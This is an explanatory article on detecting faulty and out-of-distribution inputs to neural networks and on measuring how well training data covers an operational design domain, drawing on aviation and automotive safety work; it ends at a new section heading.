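# Detecting faulty and unfamiliar inputs to neural networks, and measuring how well the data covers the input space

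## What an input fault is and why a network does not notice one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. After training, the network computes an output for any array of numbers of the right size, and no step checks whether the array came from a working sensor or resembles the examples. An input fault is an input outside the set that the designers specified, whether it comes from a broken sensor, a corrupted signal or an unforeseen situation. To guard against such faults, designers need to state which inputs the system should handle and measure how much of that range the data covers before the system runs. They also need a monitor, a component that accepts or rejects each input, or the network's output for it,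 during operation.

When the air around a car cools sharply, the camera lens can fog over. The camera still delivers images of the usual size, but with halos across them. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, tested this in a driving simulator by overlaying condensation on every frame sent to a network that steers from a single front camera. At each step the network outputs five waypoints for the car to follow, whether the frame is fogged or clean. On clean images the car collided 4 times in 150 runs. Condensation was among the five worst of the 17 camera failures they simulated. Even when the image was entirely black, the car kept driving, and it sometimes reached its destination if the road was straight and clear.

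They also ran six object detectors, networks that draw boxes around cars, on altered street photographs. Condensation and ice over a large part of the image severely reduced the performance of all six. Under a blur through which a person could still make out the cars, no detector reached an average precision of 0.6, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for two-dimensional boxes on clean images. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cars a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A detector that misses every car in a blurred image returns an empty list, as it would for an empty road.

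Something similar may have happened on public roads. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. Tesla had already installed software to detect a degraded camera view. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either missed the glare or other obscuring condition or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, and the driving system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, which is a further stage of investigation and not a finding of a defect. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks Tesla about design strategies and testing.

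### Why the answer looks confident

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of *K* classes. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into confidences:

$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The network's confidences add up to 100% on every input, so it cannot output "I do not know". A designer can add a "none of these" class, but its score is just one more in the same sum, and any other class can still score higher.

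With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference *d* between the scores, and the formula simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose a linear classifier computes *d* as a weighted sum of the input numbers. An input with *d* = 1 gets a confidence of 73%. If an amplifier with the wrong gain multiplies every number in that input by 10, *d* becomes 10 and the confidence rises to 99.995%, even though the larger input is no more typical of its class.

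Many deep networks also make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use ReLUs, which are operations that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units in a network stay positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one such function in each.

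Multiplying almost any input *x* by a growing factor α moves the point αx outward along a straight line. Because each region is convex, the line cannot re-enter a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. In that region, every score has the form $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The lead of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ grows linearly with α, and its confidence tends to 100%. The theorem needs only that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in a region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the scores by a constant, does not help, because a larger α cancels the division.

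Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up forever. They therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by scaling up random noise until the network gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. It was less confident on real but unfamiliar photographs. Its average top confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. That is still far above the 10% that an even spread over ten classes would give.

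A radial basis function network behaves differently because its scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the stored training points. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the confidences even out at 1/*K*. Training can also make a ReLU network less confident on some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained one to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby variants with the highest confidence they could find. Its confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no increase in test error. Its confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much closer in style to the training set. Scaling noise by a median factor of 45 still raised the network's confidence to 99.9%.

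### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

If the network gives no warning, some other part of the system has to. Safety engineers wrote that down as a requirement long before the theorem. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, asked what someone would have to show before a network could do more than advise a human in medicine, industrial control or defence. Their answer takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It rests on four criteria:

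- the network's mapping from inputs to outputs matches the intended function, or a stated part of it;
- its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns;
- it tolerates faults in its inputs;
- it does not create hazardous outputs.

Under the third criterion, a fault is "an input that lies outside the specified input set", whatever the cause. An image taken through a cracked lens and an image of a road layout that nobody thought of are both faults if the specification doesn't include them. Without a specification, the term has no meaning. An input outside the set is a fault even if the network gives the correct answer for it.

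Kurd and Kelly permit two responses to a fault. Either the network detects and suppresses the input, or the designers ensure a safe state "with respect to the output and weight configuration". They mention weights because they also had in mind networks that keep learning in service, where one bad input could make later outputs wrong too. Most networks deployed today have fixed weights.

A 1999 thesis by Venema at the University of Groningen describes two designs. A gating network receives only data from a validated area of the input space. A guarded network receives all data, and something else checks that its behaviour stays reasonably close to what is expected. Kurd and Kelly list gating as a way to tolerate input faults and guarding as a way to avoid hazardous outputs. A gate that admits temperatures from −40 to 60 °C stops a reading of 900 °C, but it passes the readings of a broken thermometer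 stuck at 20 °C. A guard on the output might catch the result of the stuck reading, but only if someone can say what a reasonable output would be.

An engineer can often say which outputs are safe for a controller that sets a valve. This is much harder for a network that names the object in a picture, because "pedestrian" and "empty road" are both ordinary outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) observes that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks against which to check the answer. Kurd and Kelly say that the third criterion, tolerance of input faults, is optional and depends on the application. It would add little if the outputs were safe whatever the input, as the fourth criterion demands. Nobody can guarantee that in perception, so the inputs need checking.

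The criteria set out what to demonstrate but not how to demonstrate it. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007) later built them into a safety lifecycle for development in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*. But a "specified input set" is easy to define for a thermometer and very hard for a camera. Later work replaces the single set with three.

### Three sets of inputs that do not coincide

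The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of operating conditions "under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as ...", according to the European aviation regulator EASA, which Dario and colleagues quote. These conditions may include limits on weather, place and time of day. An input is inside the ODD if it arises under those conditions. The ODD is the closest modern concept to Kurd and Kelly's specified set.

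In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data; all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular network is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as $D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where *f* is the network and Ω(*x*) is the right answer. Retraining the network changes its scope but not the ODD or the data.

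| Set | What fixes it | How to tell whether an input belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | A written specification | Measure the stated conditions, where a sensor for them exists |
| In-distribution inputs | The process that produced the training data | Estimate from samples; the boundary is vague |
| Model scope | The trained network and the right answers | Compare the output with the right answer, which nobody has during operation |

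The three sets do not always coincide, though designers hope they will. An OOD input can lie inside the model scope. Guérin and colleagues brightened a test photograph of a cat by a factor of 4, far beyond anything in the training set, and the network still labelled it a cat. A familiar input can also lie outside the scope. The same network mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog from the standard test set for its training data. It was right on 93.7% of the unaltered test images, so about one familiar image in sixteen lay outside its scope. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the training data itself usually contains such errors.

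Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues worked with LARD, a public collection of synthetic images of runways as seen from a landing aircraft. They specified a cone of permitted approach positions and angles. Its limits included a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and an angle of no more than 4° to either side. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay inside the cone, so they removed the other 4,344 before training. A network trained on the whole collection would have had in-distribution inputs that its specification forbids.

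The set that an input falls outside helps determine who should make the repair. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the remedy is to keep the car out of China or rewrite the specification. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data, so someone has to collect more images. If the network failed to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training, more images may not help, and the developers have to change the training.

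These sets do not have sharp boundaries, as Guérin and colleagues show for in-distribution inputs. When they brightened the whole test set by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no clear point at which the images became OOD. They also cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training examples. Strictly, only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution. Researchers get around this by choosing to treat the test set as in-distribution and some other collection as OOD, and their results depend on that choice.

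Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should target the model scope and reject wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. This is a sound way to judge monitors, since wrong answers cause the damage, but it is less complete as a plan for building them. The right answer is unknown during operation, so the monitor has to rely on clues such as an unfamiliar input or a breached operating limit. Dario and colleagues keep a separate monitor for each of the three sets, and in their runway-detection experiment the monitors caught largely different errors.

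The terminology is also unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the features on which the output depends are missing from the network's internal representation. A monitor can look for this in operation, but it is different from the output being wrong, because a network may form all the right features and still misplace the runway.

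### Changes of appearance and changes of content

Covariate shift, one of the two main kinds of OOD input, changes how inputs look, through light, noise or blur, but leaves the right answer unchanged. Hodge and colleagues write this as a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input, stays constant. They list sensor faults among the causes, along with weather and one-sided sampling of the training data. A blurred camera fits this definition well, but another of their examples, software that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, does not. The number 30 now means a cold day instead of a hot one, so the right response to the same input has changed.

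Semantic shift changes what inputs contain. The standard case is an object class that was absent from the training data, and Dario and colleagues also include new attributes of known classes and unusual interactions between objects. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will be wrong about a frog whatever it answers, so rejecting the input loses no correct answer. Under covariate shift the network may still be right, as it was about the bright cat, and rejecting the input then discards a correct answer.

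A fogging lens causes covariate shift at first. The pedestrian is still in the picture, and "pedestrian" is still the right answer. Once the fog hides the pedestrian completely, the right answer is no longer clear. Guérin and colleagues raise the same question about their brightest photograph of a dog and leave it open.

### Scores, alarms and two ways of counting them

Most monitors compute a score, a number meant to be higher for more suspicious inputs, and compare it with a threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system can switch to a fallback, some simpler or safer behaviour. The simplest score for a classifier is one minus its top confidence.

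A false alarm is the rejection of an input that the network would have handled correctly, but in studies that judge inputs only by their origin, it is the rejection of any in-distribution input. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 unaltered test images and 1,000 brightened by a factor of 3, and rejects exactly the brightened ones. Judged by origin, it has no false alarms and misses nothing. At the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues report, however, it stops 448 of the network's errors, misses the 63 among the unaltered images, and discards 552 correct answers.

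Two figures recur in studies that judge by origin. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one; 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Hein and colleagues report both for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, using its top confidence as the score:

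| OOD inputs | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| Random noise, smoothed | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| Noise altered to maximise confidence | 0.035 | 100% |

At the 95% threshold, the monitor accepts more than three-quarters of the house numbers, despite an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would reject too many good inputs to be usable, while a running system has to use just one. In the last row, the score does much worse than guessing because the noise was selected to make the network confident, and nearly all of it scores as less suspicious than a real photograph.

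## Listing the operating conditions and counting which ones the data covers

To check whether a dataset covers conditions such as "daytime landings in good weather", engineers must first define those conditions numerically. They write the operational design domain (ODD) as a list of parameters, each with a permitted range, and specify the relations between them. They then divide each range into intervals and count how many combinations of intervals occur in the data. Coverage is the share of combinations that occur. It depends heavily on how wide the intervals are and which combinations the engineers leave out, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing those choices.

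### Parameters, ranges and relations

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) describes how to do this for aviation. The developer starts from the conditions under which the whole system will operate and refines them into an operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the network. Some parameters carry over, such as altitude. Others come from the sensor, such as brightness, contrast, or camera blur from vibration.

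The network's operating range can be narrower than the system's. If a camera-based landing aid performs badly in haze, its developer might restrict the network to visibility above 5 km, even though the aircraft also lands in lower visibility. The aircraft then needs other guidance below 5 km. In exceptional cases, EASA also accepts a wider range for the network than for the system, where this improves the network's performance.

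The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the aircraft had to stay within 4° to either side of the approach, so it could be about 390 m off the centreline at 3 nautical miles but only about 10 m off at 0.08 nautical miles. Independent ranges for distance and sideways offset would form a rectangle. About half of it would lie outside the 4° cone, including positions 390 m to the side of the runway just before touchdown.

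Some combinations of values cannot occur, even though each value is permitted on its own. EASA calls these infeasible corner cases; snowfall at 30 °C would be one. Coverage can never reach 100% while they remain on the list, but if the developer also removes a combination that is merely rare, nobody will look for the missing data.

The choice of parameters matters even more. If "condition of the lens" is not on the list, a dataset with no fogged images can still reach full coverage. EASA therefore wants subject experts to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies, including loosely defined parameters such as weather. Developers can also start from a published list. For road vehicles, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites PAS 1883, a taxonomy from the British Standards Institution (2020) that groups conditions into scenery, environment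 and moving objects.

### What regulators ask of the data

EASA wants datasets to be both complete and representative. A complete dataset has examples throughout the ODD. One check EASA suggests is to divide the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension per parameter, and count the examples in each. A representative dataset has examples in the right proportions, sampled independently from the distribution expected in the input space.

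For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the observed distribution with the expected one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies this idea to one parameter at a time, then checks completeness separately. The second check is necessary because a dataset can match the expected distribution of each parameter and still miss combinations of them. Suppose half of all operation is at night, half is in rain, and the two are independent. A dataset split equally between dry nights and rainy days has the right proportions of night and rain, but no rainy nights.

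Objective DM-08 in the concept paper says that the applicant should confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate. EASA goes further in its anticipated means of compliance, which describe how an applicant could meet the objective. It expects the test data to span the entire ODD and to be sufficiently complete and representative. For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training set, so developers have to count coverage separately for each set. The network is untested in any region that contains only training examples.

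EASA does not define how complete the data must be. Citing MLEAP, its research project on machine-learning approval, it says developers must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a good deal of expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet prescribe tools or methods for these objectives.

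The concept paper is also not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and more advanced automation.

The binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, is to apply the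 general rules to individual areas of aviation.

EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 10. That article requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of use, to the extent that the purpose requires. The article does not set a coverage percentage. It applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the EU to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

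The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amended Act is the source for current deadlines, since many older guides still give the original dates.

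### Counting cells for a collision-avoidance system

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a count, carried out at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. The researchers divided each of the system's five input variables into intervals, and every combination of intervals is a cell.

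| Variable | Range | Intervals | Intervals after collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Vertical rate of the own aircraft | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |
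| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. Even if every row had fallen in a different cell, the data would have covered less than 4% of the grid.

To make the count manageable, Stefani and colleagues collapsed each of two variables into a single interval, which reduced the grid by a factor of 288. Collapsing a variable assumes that a test at one of its values can stand in for tests at all the others. One of the two variables is the previous advisory, which they argue keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. That is a reasonable basis for studying geometry, but a network might respond correctly when there was no earlier advisory and wrongly just after a climb advisory, and the smaller grid cannot show whether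 both cases were tested.

The justification for collapsing the intruder's vertical rate is that the intruder flies level in all the scenarios considered. The coverage figure therefore applies only to encounters with level intruders. If the real ODD includes climbing and descending intruders, collapsing the variable removes them from the count without providing any evidence about them.

The researchers next removed cells that they considered impossible or harmless. A near mid-air collision requires the vertical gap to shrink to 100 ft by the time of closest approach. With a level intruder, the gap can close no faster than the own aircraft can climb or descend, which is 3,200 ft/min or about 53.3 ft/s. If τ is the remaining time in seconds, the largest gap that can still lead to a conflict is

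$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)\ \text{ft}$$

With 10 seconds left, the bound is 633 ft, and Stefani and colleagues drop every cell with a larger gap. With about 26 seconds or more left, the bound reaches the full 1,500 ft, so they drop no cells.

This bound depends on the earlier decision to treat the intruder as flying level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the closing rate doubles and the bound at 10 seconds rises to 1,167 ft. A gap of 1,000 ft is then dangerous, although the level-flight bound excludes it. Stefani and colleagues state that the closing rate must be the sum of both aircraft's maximum rates in that case. An engineer who restores the intruder's vertical rate to the grid must also recalculate the bound.

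The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This rule removes about half of the 192,000 cells, and the altitude bound removes about a fifth of the rest, leaving 76,416.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. The claim is convincing for the altitude bound if the intruder is flying level, because the bound allows for the fastest possible manoeuvre. It is less convincing for the second rule, which assumes that the aircraft keep moving apart. If the own aircraft is 150 ft below the intruder and descending gently with 30 seconds left, a wrong advisory to climb would bring it back towards the intruder. A test of an advisory system should look for that error.

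The dataset occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the researchers removed the cells they considered irrelevant, 76,416 remained. The dataset occupied only 2,001 of these, so the final coverage was 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the cells it occupied were among those removed. Low coverage was to be expected, since nobody had designed the earlier simulations to cover the ODD. But the occupied cells held about 300 rows each on average, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. More rows from the same scenarios might fill very few new cells.

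A list of the 74,415 empty cells is more useful, because engineers can convert each cell back into an altitude, a vertical rate and a time, simulate that encounter, and repeat the count. Stefani and colleagues call coverage sufficient only when it reaches 100% of the reduced grid.

Even then, one row is enough to fill a cell, so an occupied cell shows only that someone ran the system there at least once. A cell spans 30 ft of altitude, 200 ft/min of vertical rate and one second, and the network could be right at one point in it and wrong at another. The count also doesn't depend on the network's answers, so the dataset's coverage would still be 2.62% if every row had a random advisory.

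Stefani and colleagues compare this kind of coverage with a model of software testing by Voas. A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Filling a cell meets only the first condition. An engineer still has to compare the outputs in each cell with the right answers, and needs more than one example per cell to estimate an error rate.

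Choosing the width of the intervals also takes judgement. Wide intervals make high coverage easy to reach but can hide gaps, while narrow ones increase the number of cells. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower intervals for variables with more influence on safety, but in this demonstration they used equal intervals for each variable. For larger ODDs, they also describe a grouping step, which might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. VerticalCAS has too few variables to need grouping, so the study does not show how well it works on a larger problem.

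### Counting pairs

Five variables were already too many for a full grid, and ten conditions with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposes counting pairs of values instead.

The example has three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), three road surfaces (stone, mud, tarmac) and two road shapes (straight, curvy), which give 18 combinations of all three conditions. There are only 21 pairs to cover, with 9 of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape. An image of a sunny, straight stone road covers three pairs and an image of a rainy, curvy tarmac road covers three others, so the two images cover 6 of the 21 pairs, or 29%. An image of a cloudy, curvy mud road covers three more and raises the coverage to 43%.

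With ten conditions of five values each, there are 45 ways to choose two conditions, and each choice has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. That gives 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten conditions. Covering every pair takes fewer than 1,125 examples, because each example covers 45 pairs at once. In general, with *n* conditions of at most α values each, the table has at most $\binom{n}{2}\alpha^2$ cells, so its size grows with the square of the number of conditions, whereas the full grid grows exponentially.

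Full coverage of pairs can nevertheless leave a dangerous gap. Take three conditions with two values each, and four examples:

| Weather | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Straight |
| Dry | Night | Curve |
| Rain | Day | Curve |
| Rain | Night | Straight |

Every pair of values occurs in the data, including rain with night, rain with curve, and night with curve. But four of the eight full combinations are missing, including a curve on a rainy night. Engineers can find such gaps by counting triples, though there are more of them to count. Ten conditions with five values each have 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples. Data that covers every triple can still miss a combination of four values.

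Whether covering pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must act together to cause a failure. EASA lists coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters as one anticipated way to show that developers have finished evaluating a trained model. For VerticalCAS, a table of pairs could include all five variables in only 19,280 cells. But whether two aircraft will conflict depends jointly on the gap between them, both vertical rates and the remaining time. A dataset could cover every pair and still contain no encounter in which these four values together lead to a collision. For such a system, checking pairs is a quick first step, but the variables that jointly determine a conflict need a full grid.

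Counting either pairs or full combinations requires a label for every condition in every example. A simulator records these labels automatically. For a collection of road photographs, someone has to decide whether each road is wet, and labeling errors make the measured coverage inaccurate. Some content cannot be listed as conditions, and EASA gives the backgrounds of images as an example. For such inputs, developers can measure coverage over features that a network has learned.

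### Measuring coverage without a grid

When all the parameters are continuous, engineers can treat each example as a point in space and measure how much of the ODD the points fill. Hirschle and colleagues (2024) compared three such methods, and Stefani and colleagues summarise the comparison.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. It gives a clear boundary but doesn't show how the points are spread inside. For example, the hull of four points at the corners of a square covers the whole square, even though the middle is empty. Computing the hull also takes far more computation as the number of parameters grows.

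A second method draws a sphere around each example and treats everything inside a sphere as covered. Gaps in the middle now show up, but the result depends strongly on the radius. Suppose a single parameter runs from 0 to 10, with examples at 0, 5 and 10, so that each sphere is an interval. With a radius of 1, the three intervals have a total length of 6, or 60% of the range, although a third of that length lies outside it. With a radius of 2, the total length is 12, or 120% of the range, but the stretches from 2 to 3 and from 7 to 8 remain uncovered. Clipping the spheres at the edge of the ODD and counting overlaps only once removes the excess. The radius must still be chosen, and it should reflect how far from an example the network can be trusted.

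Hirschle and colleagues favour kernel density estimation, which they consider more scalable for finding thinly covered regions. It places a smooth bump on each example and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_b(x - x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, $x_i$ is one of them, and $K_b$ is the bump of width *b*. The sum is high where examples are dense and low where they are sparse. Unlike the hull, it distinguishes a region with one example from a region with a thousand.

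Choosing the width *b* is difficult in much the same way as choosing the radius. Wide bumps hide gaps, and narrow ones make all the space between examples look empty. Engineers also have to decide what density is low enough to count as a gap. Kernel density estimation therefore works better for deciding where to collect more data than for proving that an ODD is complete. A grid is cruder, but its empty cells are easy to list and another person can check them.

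Spheres and bumps also require engineers to rescale the parameters to a common scale first. Otherwise, converting feet to metres changes a distance that combines feet with seconds, and the spheres then cover a different part of the ODD. The hull does not need rescaling, because its share of the ODD stays the same under such a conversion.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

A grid with millions of cells will always be mostly empty, and many of the empty cells may never matter in practice. A more practical figure is the probability that the next input will fall in a combination absent from the data. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives this probability without anyone having to list the missing combinations:

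$$\text{probability of an unseen combination} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of samples, and $N_1$ is the number of combinations that occur exactly once. If 120 combinations occur exactly once among 10,000 samples, the estimate is 120/10,000 = 1.2%.

This works because each sample can be treated as the next input after the other 9,999. It is new to them only if its combination occurred exactly once in the dataset, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 samples. More generally, if combination *j* has probability $p_j$, the expected value of $N_1/N$ is $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{N-1}$. This is exactly the expected total probability of the combinations still unseen after *N* − 1 samples, and one more sample barely changes it.

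The share of combinations that the data covers can be very different from the share of future inputs that fall in those combinations. With ten conditions of five values each, 10,000 samples can cover at most 0.1% of the 9,765,625 combinations. But if 120 combinations occur exactly once in the samples, about 98.8% of future inputs will fall in combinations that the data already contains, because operation is concentrated in a small part of the grid.

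The estimate holds only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs. Consecutive video frames are not independent. If a camera records 30 frames a second, a rare combination that lasts one second appears 30 times, so almost no combination occurs exactly once and the estimate falls towards zero. Engineers should count separate drives or encounters instead of frames, or keep one frame from each. The same applies to simulations that record an encounter second by second.

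Data does not meet the second condition if engineers collected it to fill gaps, or if it comes from a summer trial of a system that will also run in winter. In both cases, the 1.2% figure applies only to the data as collected, not to the system in operation.

An estimate of zero also does not prove that nothing is missing. A combination that occurs once in 20,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples. The estimate does not measure harm either, so the unseen 1.2% may be harmless oddities or may include every dangerous situation that the system will meet.

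### Weighting cells by likelihood or danger

In an even count, each cell has the same weight, whether the system will meet it every minute or once in ten years. Engineers can instead give each cell *b* a weight $w_b$ and compute

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\text{sum of } w_b \text{ over covered cells}}{\text{sum of } w_b \text{ over all cells}}$$

Suppose a car drives on dry roads 90% of the time, on wet roads 9% and on ice 1%, and the dataset has examples of dry and wet roads but none of ice. If each condition counts equally, the data covers two out of three, or 67%. Weighted by likelihood, coverage is 99%. If the engineers judge a mistake on ice to be 100 times as harmful as one on a dry or wet road, and multiply likelihood by harm, the weights become 0.90, 0.09 and 1.00, and coverage falls to about 50%.

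Weighting conditions by likelihood is the right way to estimate how often the system will meet familiar ones. Cotroneo and colleagues, whom Stefani and colleagues cite, choose software tests this way, sampling inputs according to how the software will be used. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which aims to cover all conditions evenly, can waste effort on conditions that hardly ever occur. They would let engineers filter out very unlikely cells, but only if the certification authority accepts it. This caution is sensible because a dataset that makes an event look unlikely is often too small to show how rare it is, and accidents frequently involve unlikely events.

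Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, combine the number of examples with a measure of difficulty. They describe recorded driving scenes as graphs of lanes, vehicles and other objects, and search them for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing. Scenes with the same set of patterns count as the same type. A type reaches full coverage only when it has a minimum number *n* of examples; below that, its coverage is the number of examples divided by *n*. The researchers then calculate

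$$\text{competence} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{complexity})$$

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. With *n* = 1,000, a scene type with 400 examples has a coverage of 0.4. If its complexity is 0.5, the competence is 0.2.

This corrects two weaknesses of the simple grid, because one example no longer fills a cell and harder scenes score lower. Braat and colleagues report that the score correlates with the performance of a route-planning network trained on the data. But a scene with a complexity of 0.5 can never score above 0.5, even with a million examples. A developer can therefore use the score to rank scenes by how much caution they deserve, but not to determine when a difficult scene has enough data.

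EASA requires a dataset to be both representative and complete, but these requirements conflict when some conditions are rare. A representative dataset contains each condition about as often as it occurs in operation. If a condition occurs once in 100,000 inputs, engineers need about 300,000 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To make the dataset complete, they have to seek out such conditions or simulate them, and EASA allows synthetic data for this. But adding rare cases makes the dataset less representative. If 1% of driving is on ice, adding 1,000 icy scenes to 10,000 ordinary ones makes ice at least 9% of the data.

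Without correction, one test set can rarely both estimate how often a system will fail in use and cover the rare or dangerous conditions. Engineers can keep two test sets instead. They sample the first as the system will operate, and use it to estimate the overall error rate and the probability of unseen combinations of conditions. They build the second from combinations that are dangerous or missing from the data, and report the results for each combination separately, because an average over deliberately chosen cases would not predict how often the system fails in use.

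## Measuring coverage when the inputs are images, sound or text

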